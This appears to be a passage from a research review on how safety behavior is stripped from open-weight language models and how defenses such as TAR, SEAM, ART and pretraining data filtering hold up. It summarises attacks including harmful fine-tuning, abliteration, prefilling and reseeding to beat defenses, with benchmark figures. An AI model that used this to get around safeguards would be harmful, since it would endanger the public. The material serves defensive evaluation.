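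One party pays the full cost of removal and other users pay nothing, so the average cost per user matters less than whether anyone is willing to pay and to publish the result. Suppose 500 people or groups could afford to strip a certain model, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so and sharing the result. The chance that at least one of them does is $1-0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%. To prevent a public stripped copy, a defender has to make removal too expensive or too difficult for nearly everyone who might share one, including hobbyists who enjoy the challenge and people who object to refusals on principle.

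Volkov found that a good version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 with its safety behavior removed appeared publicly 20 days after the model's release. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days, even though removing its safety behavior costs far more. The Llama removal takes less than an hour of computing, so money can't explain most of the 20-day delay. Someone had to find a method that worked and get around to using it.

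An adversary still has to pay the full price when there is no public copy of the model with its safety behavior already removed. A thief who steals a hosted model's weights may be the only outsider who has them. A criminal group that wants to strip a model it trained privately also has no such copy to download, nor does anyone who needs a new model on the day of its release.

### Where skill still matters

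Based on Anthropic's two figures, a team that had done this before would save roughly 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200. An adversary can therefore make up for a lack of practice by paying for more attempts, at least if they can tell a failed attempt from a successful one.

That ability to judge is harder to replace with computing power. Someone who tests only for refusals won't notice if a crude removal has also badly damaged the model's abilities. People who download a stripped model face the same problem, because uploaders vary in how carefully they work and what they check. A downloader may therefore need some skill to pick a model that is still competent, although getting one that complies takes none.

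Removing safety behavior from a small model with standard safety training now takes little skill. Volkov used methods that the industry already used for ordinary fine-tuning, so a programmer who has adapted a model for a legitimate purpose has done most of the same work. A very large model takes more expertise because the adversary has to split it across several GPUs and edit it without damaging it. A model trained specifically to resist removal also takes more skill, because a standard method may fail and the adversary then has to work out why.

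Skill matters again once the model is running. In one Anthropic session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The attack with GLM-5.3-Flash took 20 minutes of human attention. These times are for professional security researchers, who know which targets are promising and can recognize a working attack. An amateur might need much longer or never succeed. Finding out would require a trial in which amateurs use the stripped model.

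## Training models to resist removal

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them, so any attempt to make safety behavior harder to remove has to happen in training. The adversary can then study the finished model for as long as they like. They need a model that is both harmful and capable, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning by which of these they try to deny. Twelve try to prevent the model from becoming harmful. The other three let it become harmful but try to make it self-destruct, losing its abilities in the process. TAR is a prominent example of prevention, and SEAM of self-destruction.

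### TAR: simulating the attack during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. A training loop then runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will behave better. Over many rounds, this favors refusals that survive an attack.

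Write $\theta$ for the weights and $a$ for an attack drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of simulated attacks. The loop looks for the weights that minimize

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after the attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high if the model before the attack gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its internal activations drift from their starting values. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of resistance relative to usefulness. Without the retain loss, a developer could get perfect resistance by filling the weights with noise.

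The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ greatly affects how long a model resists an attack. An earlier approach rewarded the model when the attacker's training went badly. Models trained that way learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. To keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the subject, and the uncertainty eventually lasted throughout each simulated attack.

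Most of their tests measured knowledge rather than refusals. They gave versions of Llama 3 8B multiple-choice exams on weapons-related subjects, and guessing on these exams scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long.

| Exam subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
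| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

With the best rival method, the biology score recovered to 61.3% after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. TAR also lowered the model's score in unrelated subjects by about a sixth.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful test cases on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

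### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, relies on a conflict between two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary, benign ones. An adversary who fine-tunes on harmful answers moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against $g_a$. The model's loss on benign text, which is lower the better it predicts such text, then changes by roughly

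$$\Delta L_{\text{benign}} \approx -\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

If the cosine is positive, the loss falls, and harmful fine-tuning even helps the model with ordinary text. If the cosine is negative, every step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible. The full objective is

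$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos(g_a, g_b),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weightings. The unlearning loss $L_{\text{ul}}$ pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage. The loss $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turns out to keep its ability intact. When Wang and colleagues left out $L_{\text{up}}$, the model did little better than guessing. When they left out the cosine, attacks no longer damaged it.

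On Llama 2 7B, adding SEAM lowered the average score on four ability tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Under the heaviest attack, the average fell below 30%, and on some tests the model scored close to chance. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if harmfulness rose above 10% while ability stayed above 30%, and none of their main attacks met both conditions.

SEAM did less well when it was trained on half of the harm categories and attacked with the other half. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left ability at 49.7%, so it narrowly succeeded by the paper's own rule, though the undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness. The paper also leaves open whether an adversary could train for a specific harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities. This might be possible because the formula describes small steps near the released weights,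 and an attack that moves far enough may reach a region where the two gradients no longer conflict.

### How the claims held up

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests of TAR's biology version and of RepNoise, an earlier defense that tries to turn a model's internal activity on harmful requests into random noise. The repeat tests used the developers' published models and began with the developers' own attack code.

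Much of the resistance depended on chance, so an adversary whose first attack fails may succeed by trying again. In two of the attacks that TAR's developers had reported, the biology score stayed near the level of random guessing, and in a third it reached about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the original model. RepNoise's developers had always fed the attack data to the model in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, RepNoise failed in some runs, with harmfulness almost as high as in the undefended model.

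Averaging the results had hidden another weakness. An early version of the TAR paper reported the mean result of 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two trained a small set of added weights, a technique that needs less computing power, and those two largely broke the defense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 attacks leave the exam score at 25% and two raise it to 65%. An adversary would use one of the two that work and get 65%, but the average is about 28%, which makes the defense look successful.

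The knowledge that TAR was supposed to hide was also still in the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text its developers had chosen as harmless, it regained most of its biology score. That text couldn't have taught it the forbidden material, so TAR must have suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. With an earlier release of the TAR model, putting the exam questions into an ordinary chat format alone raised the score from about 25% to over 45%. A later release fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

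Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR resisted some attacks. Its resistance seemed to depend on instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which ruined the model before the attack could make progress. Attacks with a more stable start succeeded consistently. TAR's developers had found a similar fault in the earlier approach.

Other defenses have had similar trouble. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps at best. One step usually processes several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. At 32 examples per step, for instance, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. TAR's developers stated both their original and revised claims in steps, first claiming resistance to as many as 5,000 and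 later to hundreds.

Even a correctly tested defense may fail against an attacker who trains the model for longer. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses, not including TAR or SEAM, to four models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning far longer than usual. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 under the most aggressive training, all six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost ability, which is a partial success for the defender.

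Resistance to removal also has a theoretical limit, at least for defenses that work by slowing training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defense that provably slows fine-tuning by an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about a defense of this broad type can restore the original speed by making the model larger, and that the extra size grows only in proportion. They conclude that lasting resistance would need some other mechanism.

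### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

Every developer had chosen its own attacks and scores, so the published results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models under one set of rules. They attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data in different ways, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one disturbs its internal activity while it runs.

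For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings, for 7,560 trials in total. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This search addresses two of the problems that Qi and colleagues found. One badly chosen setting can no longer make a defense look strong, and the worst case counts separately from the average.

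An automated judge scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies in a specific and convincing way scores close to 1. A model's score is the average over all the test requests. A model that scores 0.74 might have complied with nearly all the requests but given answers of middling quality, so the score isn't the percentage of requests it complied with. An answer can also be convincing enough to score close to 1 and still be wrong.

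All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique, gave the highest score for 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an adversary loses little by choosing the simplest version.

Hardening the models helped little. TAR brought the worst case for Llama 3 8B down from 0.88 to 0.76, the largest improvement of the five. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the ability test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model had to score only about 16%. A developer willing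 to give up that much ability could release a much weaker model instead.

A defense called CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, kept the ability score at 45%. It made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, where the average score stayed at 0.85 and the worst case went from 0.88 to 0.87. It did reduce accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, after which the CRL model scored 0.26 and the undefended model scored 0.35.

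Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. On the two chat models, four left the average harmfulness score under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended version's. Two others cut the Llama models' capability scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet harmfulness scores after attack were still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered the harmfulness score after attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

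In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Plain harmful fine-tuning brought the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. It brought Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen3 to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model. Hossain and colleagues ran only 30 trials for each of the larger models and didn't test any hardened models of that size.

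### Attacks that skip training

TamperBench's nine attacks do not include prefilling or abliteration, the two methods that need neither gradients nor written harmful answers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried both on models they had hardened with SEAM and TAR. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, always in the same order.

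| Method | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13%, 5%, 7% | 2%, 0%, 1% | 5%, 4%, 29% |
| Prefilling | 20%, 10%, 11% | 6%, 7%, 10% | 9%, 13%, 27% |
| Abliteration | 85%, 97%, 97% | 73%, 96%, 93% | 26%, 62%, 33% |
| Both | 86%, 99%, 98% | 73%, 88%, 87% | 28%, 43%, 38% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. Abliteration doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it never triggers the damage that SEAM sets up. The SEAM model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 63.0% to 61.5% after abliteration, a loss well within the 10% limit.

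TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much. One table in the paper gives 33% for abliteration of the TAR model on the third set of requests, and another gives 77% for what should be the same test. Kuo, Smith and Yadav suggest that TAR resists more because its training suppresses harmful behavior more strongly.

The low rates for prefilling are weak evidence of resistance because the team used a single fixed opening. FAR.AI tested 23 kinds of opening and reached far higher rates on most large recent models.

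The abliteration rates, by contrast, are for an adversary who gets many tries. The team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it harmfully. Someone who wants a stripped model to use or share has to pick one version. When the team used separate test requests to pick the best version, the SEAM model complied with 58%, 84% and 8% of the requests in the three sets, and the TAR model with 6%, 30% and 40%. With ten versions instead of one, the SEAM rates rose to 70%, 96% and 93%, close to the rates for all 96. Running each request through ten versions is a small burden for someone who needs only a few answers, but a larger one for someone who wants the model to work unattended.

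Both defenses also made the model less useful to honest users.

| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge exam | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.0% | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 2.4% |

The TAR model lost 30% of its exam score, three times the loss TamperBench allows an adversary. This loss affects everyone who downloads the model, even though the defense is needed only against the few who attack it.

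### Training against abliteration

Kuo, Smith and Yadav also proposed a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which borrows TAR's idea of simulating the attack. At intervals during training, ART finds the abliteration that does most to make the model harmful. Training then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful answers. With $\tilde{\theta}$ for the abliterated weights, $y^-$ for harmful answers and $y^+$ for refusals, the objective is

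$$-\gamma_{\text{ar}} \log \text{CE}(\tilde{\theta}, y^-) + \gamma_{\text{ret}}\,\text{CE}(\theta, y^+),$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the $\gamma$ values are weightings. Minimizing the objective makes harmful answers unlikely after abliteration and keeps refusals likely before it.

The team compared ART with the other defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives attack success rates on one set of requests.

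| Defense | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART recovered about a third of the safety behavior that abliteration had removed, but on its own it did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helped against both methods, but the model still complied with 43% to 67% of harmful requests. On a small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

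In this table, SEAM barely reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to counter. It may still have damaged the fine-tuned models as intended, but the comparison doesn't report how capable they were. Success rates in this table also aren't comparable with those in the earlier one, because the team used a different automated judge. That change probably explains much of why abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR here but only 26% in the earlier test on the same kind of request.

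Other developers report better results against abliteration. According to Young, one kind of training against it cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and another cut it by about 95%. The extended-refusal training described earlier lowered general knowledge scores by only 0.5% to 1.3%, far less than TAR. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to disguise the refusal signal so that an adversary couldn't locate it. This improved refusal after abliteration by about 15 points on Gemma 2 9B but made that model somewhat less useful. On Llama 3 8B, the improvement was only about 2 points.

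These results may depend on narrow tests, just as TAR's did. *INSEP* reports that no earlier defense against abliteration had faced more than one attack of that type. It also warns that a single harm score counts gibberish as safe, so a defense can look good by breaking the model. Its own method trains harmful and harmless requests to look alike along the refusal direction. If $p$ is how far a request's internal representation lies along that direction, the training reduces

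$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})},$$

the squared distance between the two group averages relative to the spread within each group. When $d$ is near zero, the two groups overlap, and an adversary who compares them learns little about what to remove. Extra training terms keep the model refusing harmful requests by other means. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the method had the best overall score of seven defenses against four kinds of abliteration and prefilling. The study leaves out harmful fine-tuning, so it has the opposite gap from the early tests of TAR and SEAM.

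### The cheapest method sets the cost

An adversary is free to choose among methods, so a defense can't make removal more expensive than the cheapest one that still works. If method $m$ costs a particular adversary $c_m$, counting their time as well as their money, the cost of removal is

$$C = \min_{m} c_m,$$

taken over all the methods that leave the model useful enough for their purpose. Suppose that fine-tuning a certain model costs $50 and abliterating it costs $5. A defense that makes fine-tuning a thousand times as expensive raises its cost to $50,000 and leaves $C$ at $5. These prices are invented, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav found this pattern with SEAM.

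A developer who claims tamper resistance should test the hardened model against prefilling and abliteration before spending weeks on elaborate fine-tuning attacks. A model that passes those tests may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. ART on its own helped against abliteration but left the model as open to fine-tuning as before. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safety behavior, such as deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing it, and note that nobody had yet used these to attack hardened models.

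There are too many possible methods for anyone to test them all, so Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. A similar rating for a model might list the number of fine-tuning steps it withstood, the amount of harmful data used, the ability it lost, and whether anyone tried abliteration. A buyer or regulator could use this rating even if the model eventually fails.

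### What delay is worth

Supporters of this research can reply that a defense, like a safe, can be useful without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues define the goal as making harmful changes "sufficiently onerous" rather than impossible. Qi and colleagues accept that the defenses they broke may still make attacks harder for some adversaries.

The reply is most convincing for people who aren't trying to remove safety behavior. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data won't search for the setting that defeats a defense, and CRL reduced the accidental damage from such fine-tuning without lowering the model's ability score. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with little training and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned a defense called Booster against it, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56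 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the same defense left scores of at least 0.82.

Delay is less useful against deliberate removal from a public model, because it ends for everyone once one person succeeds and shares the result. A good version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 without the safety behavior took 20 days to appear, although the computing took under an hour. A defense that raised the computing time to ten hours would hardly have changed the date, but one that forced people to invent a new method might have added weeks. The extra time would help if others used it, for example, to fix software flaws that the model can find.

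A thief with the stolen weights of a hosted model may have no public stripped copy to fall back on and no community working on the problem. The thief must then supply all the extra resources and skill that hardening demands, and even a few days' delay could give the developer time to warn the people at risk. But hardening reduces a hosted model's ability as much as an open model's. If the loss is as large as it was with TAR, the developer's paying customers would have to use the weaker model every day to guard against a theft that might never happen.

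## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Hardening a model's refusals at best delays their removal. A developer can instead assume that someone will remove them and try to ensure that the model contains little dangerous knowledge, since the harm it can do without refusals depends on what it learned in training.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and its stripped version. At FAR.AI, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimated it for Llama 3 models of five sizes. They knew of no public set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be a risk in itself, so they multiplied two easier measurements. Let $A$ be a model's score on a multiple-choice exam in weapons-related biology, and $c$ the share of 283 requests about biological weapons that it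 complies with. Then

$$\text{safety gap} = A_{\text{stripped}}\,c_{\text{stripped}} - A_{\text{released}}\,c_{\text{released}}.$$

The exam questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The team also took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options, so a refusal couldn't hide the model's knowledge.

The table uses their published rates. They removed safety behavior from the four smaller models by abliteration. They couldn't abliterate a model as big as the largest one, so they fine-tuned it on 51 labeled harmful completions.

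| Weights | Exam score | Complied as released | Complied when stripped | Capability as released | Capability when stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

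Removing the safety behavior changed the exam scores by one point at most, so Meta's safety training had left the knowledge in place. Someone who tested only the released versions would have rated the largest model about as safe as the smallest.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow, but the 70-billion-weight model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one, only because its released version already complied with 18% of the requests. A small gap can therefore mean a weak safeguard, and the capability of the stripped model is the better measure of danger. The figure for the 405-billion model is also too low for a fair comparison, since the same fine-tuning brought the 70-billion model to only 0.64.

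Always choosing the longest answer on the exam scores 46%, according to a later study of filtering, so the smallest model's 57% may reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of biology. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

### Unlearning and how fast it comes undone

To make a model less capable after an adversary strips its safety behavior, a developer has to limit the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of a subject. It is attractive because it avoids the high cost of repeating pretraining.

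In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and then tried to get the knowledge back. The original model scored 70% on the biology exam. After unlearning, the eight versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing.

The team first tried five attacks that change only the prompt. The best of these raised the scores to between 27% and 39%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have judged several of the methods successful. The team then attacked the models' weights and internal activity, and seven of the eight models recovered to scores between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning accounted for most of this recovery, with no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points.

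Like refusal training, unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject, best balanced forgetting and usefulness. Its model scored 26% after unlearning, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best attack on the model itself. TAR was the exception, at 36%, but its model struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable".

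### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is this hard to remove, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it. Pretraining data filtering means taking documents on a dangerous subject out of the training text before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. It works like this:

1. Collect examples of the unwanted subject. The team used 24,453 scientific documents.
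2. Have a language model extract the specialist terms from them to make a list.
3. Search all the training text for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in, and this cheap search clears more than 90% of documents.
4. Pass the remaining documents to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labeled examples. It judges whether a document really covers the subject or only shares some vocabulary with it, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold.
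5. Replace what was lost with other text, and train the model from scratch.

The classifier stage keeps harmless documents that the keyword list would remove, and it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the last phase of training, which used higher-quality text, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. For the main phase, the team used only the keyword list, which removed 8.42% of documents, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting the unwanted subject through.

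Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens of text, which was filtered for some models and unfiltered for others. The standard exam was easy to game, so they used two harder versions. One left out every question that three other models had guessed from the answer options alone. The other didn't show the options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss from filtering on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

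They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the biology documents twice over, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which only suppresses knowledge the model still has, but it didn't teach the filtered models the biology they had never learned. This result matters for ordinary companies that fine-tune models on harmless data.

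These models were modest, though. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard exam, and none of the models had learned to hold a conversation. A stronger model might infer more of a subject from the data that remains after filtering.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the summary with each question.

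It is not yet known how much this helps an adversary. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it, so a model that only repeats the paper adds little. But a model might combine fifty papers or spot an error in a plan. Human experts search the literature better than novices, and Casper and colleagues expect that models that know a subject may have the same advantage over models that don't, though they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

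The team also tried adding documents with false biology to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to teach than an ignorant one. It was not meaningfully harder, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Which dangers a filter can reach

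The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. Casper and colleagues similarly report in their review that removing an entire field of science or engineering has produced durable safeguards, while removing toxic text, examples of compliance with harmful requests, or a niche scientific topic has not.

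O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that precise facts, such as how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory, come from a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily infer them. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal requires no special facts. Models trained on text without toxic material have sometimes been easier to manipulate, possibly because their training included fewer examples of what they were supposed to avoid. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training for fraud, harassment or most ordinary crime.

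It is less clear whether filtering would work for cybersecurity. The field is technical, which should favor filtering, but attackers and defenders need the same understanding of how software fails. A filter that removed it would also make the model worse at fixing flaws and perhaps at programming generally. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. This is a serious limitation because the evidence of danger from current open-weight models is strongest for hacking. The biology experiments give no reason to think that a developer could have filtered the hacking ability out of GLM-5.3 and still had a good programming model.

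Even when a subject is suitable for filtering, the result depends on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and they can't tell why some filters work and others don't, because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Images and text in other languages may also get past a filter built for English. Anthropic's research on distilled models suggests that a model may also acquire a dangerous ability from data that looks innocent.

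### Results from 2026

The experiments published in 2026 mostly test whether filtering will still work as models grow. The results are encouraging about how much ability a filter removes, but less encouraging about how long the removal lasts.

Some harmless text is lost because filters discard whole documents over a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The effect grew with model size. For the largest model, removing medical tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing whole documents reduced it as much as cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two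 medical exams and kept its other abilities, apart from a slight loss in biology.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop the model from learning to refuse questions about it, which is a common worry. In one test, after the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

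Under fine-tuning, however, document filtering had only a small advantage over unlearning. The document-filtered version of the largest model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to regain its medical ability as the unlearned version did, and the token-filtered version needed 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found document filtering more than ten times as durable as the safeguards they compared it with.

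In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

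| Weights | Documents filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, the largest model was about 20 times as hard to teach as with filtering alone. Its general ability declined only slightly, though its knowledge of biology declined more. The trend is promising, though Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model. But the starting point of a hundred thousand tokens is very low, roughly the length of one book, and two million tokens is only about 20 books.

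The gap between one book and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* probably comes more from the tests than from the filters. Predicting medical text as well as a small model that knows little medicine is an easy standard to meet, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a larger model could answer difficult questions. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models scored below the document-filtered ones throughout the attack.

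*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard it is to recover knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins rather than from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded all viral proteins. Filtering hurt predictions about viruses more in larger models than in smaller ones, and it left the larger models' predictions about other proteins nearly unchanged. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the unfiltered ones.

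Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Larger models took more computation to recover, but even the largest needed only $47 to $79 of rented GPU time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the adversary already has suitable data.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Maiwald and colleagues cite work on language models of up to 5 billion weights that also found filtering has a greater effect as models grow. They think recovering the filtered knowledge could take enough resources to be a real obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has shown this.

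### What the adversary needs instead

Prefilling, abliteration and training on a single request can get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but they don't add knowledge. If a subject was filtered out of the model's training data, its answers on that subject would still be poor. To improve them, the adversary has to train the model on the subject, which requires relevant data and enough computing power.

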